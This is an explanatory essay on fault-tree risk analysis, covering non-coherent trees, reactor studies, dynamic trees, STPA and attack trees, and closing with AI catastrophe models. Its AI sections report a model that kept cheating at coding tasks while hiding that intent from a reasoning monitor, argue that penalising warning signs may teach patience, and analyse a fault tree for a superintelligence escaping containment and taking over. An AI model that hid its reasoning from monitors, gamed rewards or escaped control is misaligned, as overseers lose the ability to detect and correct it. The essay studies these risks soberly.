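If P(A) is greater than P(C), the bracket is negative, and lowering P(B) raises the risk. A gas leak is enough to cause an accident while the power is on, and a failure of the backup cooling is enough while it is off. Making the power more reliable therefore raises the risk exactly when a leak is more likely than a backup cooling failure.

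| Probability of a gas leak | Accident risk if power fails half the time | Accident risk if power fails one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.055 |

Cutting the leak probability to 0.05 lowers the risk with either power supply and makes the better supply the safer choice, so none of this is a reason to buy a bad one.

The condition P(A) > P(C) assumes independence. In general, working power raises the risk if a leak is more likely while the power is on than a backup failure is while the power is off. If the storms that cut the power also damage the backup cooling, so that it fails in 40 percent of power cuts instead of 10 percent, reliable power is safer even with the leaky pipes.

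*Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis* (Beeson and Andrews, 2003) describes a high-pressure gas pipeline with the same logic. When a detector senses a leak, a controller closes an isolation valve. If the valve stays open, gas keeps escaping and may reach an ignition source. If the valve closes, the sudden stop sends a shock back through the gas, which can burst the pipe just in front of the valve, next to a permanent ignition source. A relief valve is meant to divert the gas before that happens.

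One prime implicant therefore combines a leak, a working controller, a working isolation valve and a failed relief valve. Once there is a leak, a working isolation system makes an accident more likely if the relief valve is more likely to fail than the escaping gas is to meet an ignition source. Beeson and Andrews conclude that the relief valve is the safety device to improve first.

### Modelling errors and real hazards

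Many engineers distrust non-coherent fault trees. Ruijters and Stoelinga, citing the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*, write that such a tree "often indicates an error in modeling". Under the handbook's No Miracles rule, analysts should not count on a lucky failure to stop an accident, but they do count on one when they use a NOT gate. In *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, Andrews and Beeson (2003) defend non-coherent trees but concede that a design seems bad if its working parts contribute to failure.

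The sceptics also have a practical alternative, which is to delete the working states. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews explain in *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams* that this relies on each part working nearly all the time, so that a condition such as "the power is on" has a probability close to one. In the gas-and-power example, {A, not B} becomes {A}, which makes {A, C} redundant and leaves the minimal cut sets {A} and {B, C}. An exact calculation from these sets never understates the risk, because removing a condition cannot make an accident rarer. According to the *ASTRA* paper, *On the Exact Analysis of Non-Coherent Fault Trees* (2006), the approximation works well only if failure probabilities are low enough.

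Even when failure probabilities are low, the approximation can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the power fails one time in a thousand, and A and C are as before. The exact risk is 0.2998 and the approximate risk is 0.3001, so the estimate is very close. But better power always lowers the risk in the simplified tree, while it raises the risk in the real plant. If the power fails half the time, an owner who relied on the simplified tree would expect the better supply to lower the risk from 0.335 to 0.307, when it actually raises it from 0.20 to 0.28.

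NOT logic can also help find a remedy. Sharvia and Papadopoulos credit Johnston and Matthews (1983) with the idea of an "island of success", a safe state that operators reach by deliberately making a part fail. In the gas-and-power plant, a detector could cut the power whenever gas leaks. If the detector never fails, a leak causes an accident only if the backup cooling fails. With the better power supply, the risk falls from 0.28 to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.037, and most of the remaining risk comes from the hidden prime implicant {A, C}. By the same logic, if gas is leaking and the power is off, operators should stop the leak before restoring the power.

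Importance measures also need to change. Birnbaum importance, the risk with a part failed minus the risk with it working, is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for the power supply. Andrews and Beeson replace it with two probabilities. The power is "failure-critical" if its failure would cause the accident, which here requires no leak and a failed backup, with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. It is "repair-critical" if restoring it would cause the accident, which requires a leak and a working backup, with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. They rank parts by the sum of the two, which is 0.34 for the power supply. The sum measures how often the power decides the outcome, but not whether its failure or its repair is more likely to cause the accident, so an engineer needs both numbers before deciding whether to improve a part.

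Andrews and Beeson's example shows how easily the method can mislead. When gas leaks, a computer must shut down the process, warn the operator with a lamp and siren, and cut power to the affected area. Their top event is that the operator gets the warning but the shutdown and the power cut both fail. This requires the alarm and computer to work and two relays to fail.

Without the NOT logic, a computer failure would wrongly appear as a minimal cut set of order one, because it prevents both the shutdown and the power cut. But the failure would also silence the alarm, so it cannot cause this top event. Sharvia and Papadopoulos report that an earlier paper by Andrews, on systems with several tasks, had found such "false" cut sets.

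However, Andrews and Beeson also say that if both relays and the alarm have failed, nobody should repair the alarm until the system's state changes, because the repair would cause the top event. This is poor advice for the people on site, who won't know that gas is leaking until the alarm is repaired. The repair causes the top event only because the analyst chose one bad outcome as the top event and left out a worse one. So the sceptics are right that a non-coherent tree needs checking, and a good first check is whether the top event is worse than what would happen otherwise. The pipeline example passes this check, since a burst next to an ignition source is a real accident that closing the valve helps to cause.

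### When people offset a safeguard

A safeguard can also raise the risk because of how people respond to it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear facilities needed more guards. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could produce less security. An extra guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, which Sagan treats as a common-mode error. Guards might shirk because they expect others to be watching. The people running a site might take more risks because they feel safer, which he calls overcompensation.

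These effects leave the fault tree coherent, because an honest, alert guard never helps an intruder, however many other guards there are. Shirking changes the probabilities in the tree. As an invented example, suppose a single guard misses one intruder in ten. Two equally alert guards who miss intruders independently would both miss one in a hundred. If each relaxes because of the other, the pair does worse than the single guard only once each misses more than about 32 percent of intruders (0.32² is about 0.1), which is more than triple the original error rate.

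Each added guard also adds a basic event to the fault tree, because that guard could be an insider. Suppose each guard has a one in a thousand chance of being an insider who can defeat the others alone, and each honest guard independently misses an intruder one time in ten. An attack then succeeds with a probability of about 0.012 against two guards, 0.0040 against three and 0.0041 against four. The fourth guard slightly raises the risk because the added chance of an insider outweighs the added chance of spotting an intruder.

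The evidence for these effects is limited. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that backfiring follows from certain assumptions about behaviour, but not that real guards behave that way. Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added that hiring more guards could weaken the guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. Bunn cited interviews with guards as some evidence that this and related effects had occurred at US plants after 2001. He also pointed out that his and Sagan's arguments showed that the number of guards needs careful thought, but did not rule out a substantial benefit from having more.

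Engineers can discover that a pipeline is non-coherent by studying how its valves and gas behave, but they have to observe the guards to learn whether guards offset a safeguard's benefit.

### Safety work that hastens deployment

There are several arguments that a success in AI safety could raise the risk of catastrophe. A well-known one is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give such answers. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made the systems easier to sell.

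Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF for language models at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He describes the objection that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, "hastening progress towards dangerous capabilities". He argues that RLHF was "not that important to the bottom line", because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He adds that the more valuable the technique became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He also thinks that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. Finally, he believes that researchers needed a basic method like RLHF before they could work on harder alignment problems.

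The objection has the same form as the gas-and-power example, with haste in place of the gas leak. RLHF raises the risk if catastrophe is more likely when it works and companies speed up than when it fails and they move more slowly with cruder methods. As with Sagan's overcompensation, this depends on how people, here investors and AI companies, respond to a safety measure.

There is good evidence that RLHF makes models more useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also preferred RLHF to imitation alone in models of the same size, which counts somewhat against Christiano's "nearly as well". But preferences in a test do not show how much investment depended on the difference,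 or how soon another company would have used the method. Settling the dispute would require estimating how much earlier dangerous systems will arrive because of RLHF, and how much safety research the lost time would have produced. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, so he puts a low value on time lost early. Someone who expects the important work to take decades of theory should put a higher value on that time.

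Even if the objection is right, it doesn't follow that safety researchers should want RLHF to fail. As with the leaking gas, it may be better to deal with the haste directly.

### Small failures that serve as warnings

Another argument is that small, visible failures can prompt developers to fix a serious flaw in time, so a measure that suppresses them can raise the risk. Ajeya Cotra makes a version of this argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), where she writes that penalizing a model for warning signs "would likely select for patience", so that it learns to wait for a better opportunity instead of giving up its aims. The prime implicant is then {serious flaw, clean test results}, in which good behaviour during testing helps cause the catastrophe.

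Suppression raises the risk only if it removes fewer flaws than developers would have fixed after seeing the warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a serious flaw with probability 0.2. Without suppression, the flaw produces visible warnings in half of cases, and developers then find and fix the cause 40 percent of the time. This removes 20 percent of flaws and lowers the risk to 0.16. If safety training instead removes only 10 percent of flaws and hides the rest, the risk is 0.18. If it removes 30 percent, the risk is 0.14.

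There is some early evidence from training. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. A second model read its written reasoning and penalized signs of an intention to cheat. Under heavy training, the first model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention. The experiment shows that a penalty can hide this kind of cheating without curing it, but not how often other safety training hides flaws in the same way.

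The other half of the argument is that people respond well to warnings, but in engineering they have not always done so. The gauge at Buncefield had stuck repeatedly, and nobody had fixed it permanently by the time the tank overflowed. O-rings had been damaged on several shuttle flights before Challenger. The first 737 MAX crash led to new advice for pilots, and regulators grounded the aircraft only after the second. Applying the argument to AI requires evidence that small failures have the same causes as catastrophic ones, and that developers fix those causes rather than the symptoms.

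Researchers can also get some of the warning by provoking failures in controlled tests, without leaving products unsafe. Christiano makes the related point that people can still study models trained without RLHF.

### Alignment that almost succeeds

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* (2018) that getting alignment "mostly correct but slightly wrong" could be worse than failing completely. An AI with no interest in human values might kill everyone and fill the universe with machinery. An AI that had learned most of those values might want a universe full of conscious minds but be wrong about what is good for them.

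Whether this is non-coherent depends on the top event, as it did for the alarm that nobody was supposed to repair. If the top event is human extinction, getting closer to human values probably lowers the risk. If it is suffering on a vast scale, the prime implicant could be {an error about welfare, success in making the AI care about minds}. Someone who thinks extinction is as bad as vast suffering would have much less reason than Tomasik to worry about near misses.

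A small version of this problem has occurred. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep, so the model learned to write what people would rate worst. Such a bug would normally be expected to produce gibberish, but the text stayed fluent. Because the instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, the model learned to write only that. The result was so bad because most of the system worked, since a model that had learned nothing from the ratings could not have been optimized for the lowest ones.

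One bug shows that this kind of error is possible, but the argument requires evidence about how common it is compared with ordinary failures, and how often developers would catch it before it did harm. In this case, the developers noticed the bug as soon as training finished. The argument also requires an estimate of how much suffering an AI indifferent to people would cause, since such an AI might still create conscious minds for its own purposes.

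Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed designing AI systems so that no small error could make them produce the worst outcomes. For example, a system would not be given a full model of human values unless its task required one. This resembles improving the relief valve on the pipeline instead of removing the isolation valve. But a system that knows less about what people value may also be more likely to harm them by accident, so the proposal helps only if it adds less risk than it removes.

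## What a fixed tree of yes-or-no events leaves out

With NOT gates, a fault tree can describe an accident that a working part helps to cause. But real accidents still violate the tree's other assumptions. It includes only the causes that the analyst listed, most of them failures of single components. It also treats these causes as chance events that either happen or don't, and ignores the order in which they occur.

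### Causes that nobody listed

In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission, met Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering. The Commission had recruited Rasmussen to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. Nobody had made such an estimate for a whole nuclear plant by adding up chains of component failures. Hanauer wondered whether they dared to try, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The resulting U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took three years and cost about four million dollars.

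Rasmussen's team used event trees to trace what could follow a burst pipe or an unplanned shutdown, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main US type, and applied the results to the 100 they expected to be running by about 1980. They put the probability of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and calculated that most melts would kill nobody in the short term. They estimated the chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people in the short term at one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteorite hitting a US city.

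The study said it could not prove it had included every possible accident, but considered it unlikely that it had missed one that would significantly change the risk. Part of its argument was that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and that engineers know what conditions melt it. This is a good check on the top of a tree, because it shows that every large release must involve overheated fuel. It does not show that the analysts have found every way for the fuel to overheat.

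The Commission's successor as regulator, the NRC, then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted the method, arguing that fault trees and event trees could not be fundamentally flawed because they just implement logic. They also accepted much of the study's findings on how accidents unfold and which kinds are more likely. But they did not trust its absolute probabilities, or its claim that these were right to within a factor of five. They were sure the uncertainty was larger, though they could not say by how much, or whether the estimated risk was too high or too low.

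In one of their sharpest criticisms, Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the study's calculation for control rods, which stop the chain reaction, "boggles the mind". The study estimated the probability that three neighbouring rods would fail together, given that each rod failed with probability 0.0001. If the rods failed independently, the probability was 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred disabled all three, it was one in a million. The study multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times higher.

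They preferred an estimate that NRC staff had based on an actual failure. None of the new relays in a German reactor's shutdown system would open properly, because their plastic coating had not cured. That was one failure in 659 years of reactor operation. If technicians test the system monthly, a hidden failure lasts two weeks on average, so the system is out of action for about 1/659 × 1/26 of the time, or 0.00006. This is four to five times the study's figure.

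The reviewers thought that no tree could include everything, so analysts should aim to show that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They were not convinced that the study had shown this for fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that an omission would turn up. Others thought that missing accident sequences could raise the risk by no more than a small multiple, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had produced almost no warning signs of accidents outside the study's list. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience alone had established.

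Leaving out a cause of failure makes the calculated risk too low, but leaving out a way to recover makes it too high. The study gave little credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they did in the Browns Ferry fire, and the reviewers considered this a major source of pessimism in its estimates.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable, though it still supported wider use of the method. Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island after an unplanned shutdown. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

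The study had considered this kind of accident, ranking small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error among the important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. The reviewers trusted the ranking but not the study's estimate of total risk, and in this case the ranking was more useful.

The predicted total has been less wrong than one might expect. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the review with earlier ones by the US electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's figures were probably pessimistic and, at most, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. As described earlier, core-melt accidents have occurred at about four times the predicted rate. That counts against the claim that the figures were pessimistic, but the observed rate is based on only three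 accidents, and one of them, Chernobyl, involved a type of reactor that the study did not cover.

Readers of a finished fault tree are also poor at noticing what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested this with a tree for "a car fails to start". Some people saw six groups of causes, such as faults in the battery or the fuel system, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Others saw the tree with three of the six groups removed. Each person estimated how many starting failures out of 100 came from each branch. People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8 percent to "all other problems". Those who saw a pruned tree should have assigned that branch 7.8 percent plus the share of the missing branches.

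| Branches removed | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share that people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61.1% | 22.7% |

In the first case, the missing branches accounted for 39 percent of failures, and people who did not see those branches made up for only about 6 of the 39 percentage points. Professional mechanics also underestimated how much was missing. The "correct" shares come from people who saw the full tree, not from garage records, so the experiment does not show how often cars fail for each reason. It does show that similar people judged the same failures very differently depending on which branches they saw.

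Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. A reviewer should write down possible causes before looking at the analyst's tree, because the tree affects which causes seem important.

### Order, time and degree

A valve can be open, closed or leaking, and a fire can be small or large. Lewis and colleagues said such cases did not fit easily into the "straitjacket" of fault trees and event trees. The usual remedy is to replace one event with several. The Reactor Safety Study, for example, looked separately at breaks of different sizes in the cooling system. This works well if a few sizes are enough to determine what happens next, but less well for a fire that spreads from room to room, so analysts often simulate the fire first and use the results in the tree.

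Standard fault trees also don't represent the order in which parts fail. Suppose a pump has a standby, and a switch starts the standby when the main pump fails. If the main pump fails first and the switch breaks later, the standby is already running and the broken switch does no harm. If the switch breaks first, the standby never starts. An ordinary AND gate gives the same output in both cases.

Ruijters and Stoelinga describe several extensions of fault trees, of which dynamic fault trees are the most widely used. A dynamic tree can include a priority-AND gate, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a given order.

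```
          Standby pump never starts
                     |
              [ PRIORITY AND ]
                     |
           +---------+---------+
           |                   |
     First: switch       Second: main
        breaks            pump fails
```

Suppose the main pump has a mean life of 1,000 hours and the switch has a mean life of 10,000 hours, both with constant failure rates. On a 100-hour mission, the probability that both fail is 0.00095. The switch fails first in about half of these cases, so the probability that the standby never starts is 0.00047. The fraction is about half, even though the pump is ten times more likely to fail, because when both fail on a short mission, each failure is about equally likely to come at any time. If an accident requires three failures in one particular order, an ordinary AND gate overestimates its probability by a factor of about six,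 since three events can happen in six orders.

A spare gate represents a part that stays on standby until another part fails. A hot spare is as likely to fail on standby as in use, a cold spare cannot fail on standby, and a warm spare is somewhere in between. Suppose two pumps have mean lives of 1,000 hours and the switch between them always works. If the second pump is a hot spare, the pair is an ordinary parallel system, which fails on a 100-hour mission with probability 0.009 and lasts 1,500 hours on average. If it is a cold spare, the probability falls to 0.0047 and the average life rises to 2,000 hours.

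In all these examples, ignoring the order makes the estimate too high, so an engineer can defend the simpler tree as erring on the safe side, much like the No Miracles rule. But the simpler tree can also make the estimate too low. Suppose the two pumps share a load, and when one fails the other works harder and becomes ten times as likely to fail in any given hour. The probability that both fail within 100 hours is then about 0.069, more than seven times the 0.009 that an ordinary AND gate gives.

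Dynamic trees take much more work to solve than ordinary ones. Ten parts have 1,024 possible combinations of working and failed, but some or all of them can fail in nearly ten million different sequences. Analysts can limit the work by using dynamic gates only in the branches where order matters and solving the rest as an ordinary tree.

### Accidents in which every part does its job

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. It sent no data during its descent, so the review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could not be certain of the cause, but in 2000 it considered an early engine shutdown most likely. Each of the lander's three legs had a sensor to detect the landing, so that the software could switch off the engines. When the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the ground, the jolt could make the sensors briefly signal a landing,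 which the software would store. At about 40 metres, the software would have started to act on the sensors, found the stored signal and switched off the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

Nancy Leveson uses this accident in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to argue that safety differs from reliability. Engineers knew that the sensors could give a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software met its written requirements, but these did not tell it to ignore that signal. No part broke, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Leveson argues that such accidents are becoming more common as software connects more parts of a system, and that methods that look for component failures will tend to miss them.

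Lewis and colleagues had raised a similar worry in 1978. They pointed out that the Reactor Safety Study's method misses design defects that do not show up in component failure data. Their example was the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted itself apart in a moderate wind. Engineers could not have predicted this from records of how often cables and girders break, because the fault was in how the whole bridge responded to the wind.

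Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control action, the analyst then asks when it would be dangerous

- not to take it,
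- to take it at all,
- to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

The last step is to ask how each dangerous case could happen, including through an error in the controller's model of the system.

On the Mars Polar Lander, one control action was switching off the engines, which was dangerous while the lander was still above the ground. The analyst would then ask what could make the software register a touchdown before the lander reached the ground. One possible cause is a false signal from the legs, which can occur with or without a broken sensor.

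Defenders of fault trees reply that a tree can include the same event, classed as a command fault because the software received a wrong signal. An analyst who started with "engines stop above the ground" and worked back one step at a time would reach "software registers a landing too early" and then "sensor signals a landing when the legs unfold". This event belongs in the tree even though no part has failed. Its probability may be close to one, which would make it the most important event in the tree.

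The reply is right about the logic, but the analyst still has to think of the event, so the dispute is mainly about which method makes that more likely. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, reports that in several comparisons STPA found everything that older methods had found and many more scenarios, often ones that involved software. Leveson and Thomas are the method's leading advocates, and such results depend a good deal on the analysts' skill, so independent trials would be better evidence. People on the lander project already knew about the false signals, but this knowledge did not reach the software requirements. Either method would have helped if it had brought the right engineers together.

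STPA does not calculate probabilities, so it cannot show whether a design meets a numerical target or which of a hundred scenarios to fix first. It is therefore a poor replacement for a fault tree, though it is a good way to find events to include in one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes both methods among the tools it would adapt to AI. It also notes that AI developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, which limits how much of the model's inner workings either method can analyze.

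### Opponents who try again

The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage. Lewis and colleagues agreed with this decision because nobody could estimate the probability of sabotage with any confidence. They added that thick walls and backup cooling protect a plant against saboteurs as well as accidents. This holds only up to a point, because a saboteur can disable two redundant pumps on the same night, and could use a list of minimal cut sets to choose which components to disable together.

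Suppose three independent barriers each fail one time in ten. All three fail together with probability 0.1³, or once in a thousand trials. That may be good enough if the trials are rare accidents. But an opponent who makes a thousand independent tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63.

The figure of 0.63 assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If there is instead a 0.001 probability that the barriers share a flaw that lets the attack through, and they otherwise always hold, repeating the same attack a thousand times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once. The figure therefore applies to an opponent who keeps varying the attack, or to barriers that fail at random.

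An opponent who learns can get through in far fewer attempts. Suppose there are three independent barriers, and an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each. An intruder who learns nothing needs 1,000 attempts on average to get past all three. An intruder who can tell which barrier stopped the last attempt, and can reuse whatever worked on the earlier ones, needs only about 30, because each barrier takes ten tries on average.

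The defender can respond too. If the defender has a 1 percent chance of catching the intruder after each failed try, an intruder who learns nothing gets through before being caught only about 9 percent of the time. One who learns still gets through about 77 percent of the time, because 30 tries give the defender few chances to catch them. Hiding which barrier stopped an attempt may help the defender more than making a barrier somewhat stronger.

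Louis Anthony Cox, a specialist in risk analysis, criticized the standard treatment of such opponents in a 2008 paper on terrorism. Analysts for the US Department of Homeland Security were estimating the risk to each target as

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence the harm it would do. Cox objected that these are not separate quantities, because attackers choose targets partly by how vulnerable they are and how much harm an attack would do. An analyst who fixes the probability of attack in advance ignores the attacker's response to the defences.

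An invented example shows how this can lead to the wrong decision. Two fuel depots would suffer equal harm from a successful attack, and there is one attack a year. It would succeed 50 percent of the time at depot A and 40 percent of the time at depot B. For the same money, the owner can lower the chance of success to 10 percent at A alone, or to 30 percent at both.

| Plan | Successful attacks per year if each depot is equally likely to be the target | If the attacker picks the weaker depot |
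|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Protect A only | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Protect both | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The formula favours protecting A only, but an attacker who can see the defences would attack B instead. Cox recommended working out the attacker's best response to each plan and choosing the plan whose outcome is least bad. This requires the analyst to know what the attacker wants and what they can find out. If the attacker cannot tell which depot is weaker, fixed probabilities may be good enough.

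Engineers can keep the tree but use it to calculate something other than probability. In 1999 the security expert Bruce Schneier described attack trees, which use the same AND and OR gates but replace probabilities with the attacker's costs. The costs add up at an AND gate, where the attacker has to pay for every step, and only the lowest cost counts at an OR gate, where the attacker can choose the cheapest option. In his example of a safe, the cheapest attack is to cut it open for $10,000, so a better lock would add no protection against a thief who knows this.

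## Fault trees drawn for AI catastrophe

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) contains a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. In this scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It goes through a takeoff, in which each version creates a more intelligent one, until it becomes a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe such as human extinction. The tree has no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. Even without them, a reader can learn a good deal from the tree's gates about how many things must go wrong.

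### Six conditions joined by AND

```
                Superintelligence causes a catastrophe
                                   |
                                [ AND ]
                                   |
                +------------------+------------------+
                |                                     |
        AI gains decisive                     AI acts unsafely
            advantage                                 |
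                |                                     |
             [ AND ]                               [ AND ]
                |                                     |
     +----------+----------+               +----------+----------+
     |          |          |               |          |          |
  Takeoff    Seed AI  Containment     People fail  AI does   AI is not
    is         is        fails          to make   not do so  deterred
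 possible    created                  goals safe    itself
```

Barrett and Baum break down three of the six conditions further. A seed AI could be an AI with roughly human-level general intelligence, a specialist that is good at AI research and poor at most other things, a partial imitation of the brain, or a full emulation of one. General intelligence could also emerge from a network of AIs, and two catch-all events cover other designs, which makes seven ways to get a seed AI. Full emulation requires three events: scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Each of the other six ways is a single event.

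Containment has two layers. Takeoff limits could stop the AI from becoming superintelligent, and later measures could stop a superintelligence from gaining power. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the takeoff limits fail *or* the later measures fail, but in the next sentence they restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* nothing containing it afterwards.

The second version, with the AND gate, must be the right one. Containment fails only if both layers fail, because there is no superintelligence to contain if the takeoff limits hold, and it never gains its advantage if the later measures hold. If each layer fails independently with probability 0.1, the probability that containment fails is 0.01 with the AND gate and 0.19 with the OR gate. Takeoff limits can fail in six ways, since a takeoff can be fast or slow and can come from more hardware, better hardware or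 better software. The later measures can fail in two ways, because nobody used any or because the AI escaped. The AND gate therefore gives 12 pairs of failures that would defeat containment.

People might try to make the AI's goals safe by mathematical proof before launch, by training it during takeoff, or in some other way. Each kind of attempt can fail in five ways: nobody tries, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else fails. Each of these can happen before or during takeoff, which gives ten basic events for each kind of attempt. If one successful attempt is enough, the goals are unsafe only when all three kinds fail, which can happen through 10³ = 1,000 combinations of one basic event from each kind.

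Multiplying the alternatives gives 7 × 12 × 1,000 = 84,000 minimal cut sets. The smallest contain nine events, with two for containment, three for goals and one for each of the other four conditions. No smaller combination of events can cause the top event, so the tree has no single point of failure.

This makes the world look safer than it is. "Takeoff is possible" is a condition that either holds or doesn't, like the raised flaps that MCAS needed on the 737 MAX, rather than a failure. Building a seed AI isn't a failure from its developer's point of view either. Barrett and Baum also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that nobody could deter an AI with a decisive advantage. Counting only the failures of safety measures leaves five events, two for containment and three for goals. One careless developer could cause four of them by making no attempt to contain a superintelligence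 and none of the three kinds of attempt to give it safe goals.

The conditions also share causes that the tree doesn't show. A fast takeoff makes both containment and safe goals harder to achieve, because it leaves no time to intervene or to train the AI during takeoff. Suppose that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and that containment and goal safety each fail 90 percent of the time after a fast takeoff and 30 percent after a slow one, but are otherwise independent. Each fails 60 percent of the time overall, so the product rule gives a 0.36 probability that both fail. The correct probability is 0.45, the average of 0.81 for a fast takeoff and 0.09 for a slow one. Other shared causes may make one failure less likely and the other more likely. Barrett and Baum suggest that building a seed AI earlier could make the takeoff slower but would leave less time to design safe goals.

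The top event matters here too. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control is not itself a catastrophe. A reader who considers it one can delete the right-hand half of the tree, and the smallest cut sets then have order four.

### Gates marked "AND/OR?"

Barrett and Baum draw a second tree for the failure to make goals safe, organized by safety measure. Four of its events cover measures built into the seed AI before launch: giving it goals that will be safe once it is superintelligent, keeping its goals stable as it improves itself, keeping it open to training during takeoff, and any other measures. A fifth event covers measures that people take during takeoff.

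They label two of the gates "AND/OR?" because they did not know whether the measures substitute for each other or whether safety requires all of them. The lower gate joins the four built-in measures. If any one of them is enough for safety, the group fails only when all four fail, so the gate is AND. If safety requires all four, the group fails when any one fails, so the gate is OR. The upper gate raises the same question about the built-in measures as a group and the measures during takeoff.

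Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five fails independently with probability 0.5. The four built-in measures then fail as a group with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 if the lower gate is AND, and 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 if it is OR. Combining these probabilities with the 0.5 for the measures during takeoff gives four answers.

| Lower gate | Upper gate | Minimal cut sets | Probability that goals are unsafe |
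|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | One of order five | 0.03 |
| OR | AND | Four of order two | 0.47 |
| AND | OR | One of order one, one of order four | 0.53 |
| OR | OR | Five of order one | 0.97 |

The same five failure probabilities give a risk of catastrophe from 3 to 97 percent, depending on the gates. The gates also determine which safety work is worth doing. If the upper gate is AND, halving the failure probability of the measures during takeoff halves the risk. If both gates are OR, the same improvement lowers the risk only from 97 to 95 percent.

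Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each combination of gates. Giving all four equal weight produces an average of exactly 0.5, the same as for a single measure with a 50% chance of working. The average doesn't show how much the answer depends on an unknown. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends reporting two numbers instead. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and "plausibility" is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. His example is a die with one star and two blanks on the three sides you have seen. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has one, and its plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too.

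The same reasoning applies to the gates. Goals are unsafe under every reading of the gate only if all five measures fail, so belief is 0.03. They are unsafe under at least one reading if any measure fails, so plausibility is 0.97. This range is less convenient than a single figure of 0.5, but it shows that research on how the measures combine could change the answer completely.

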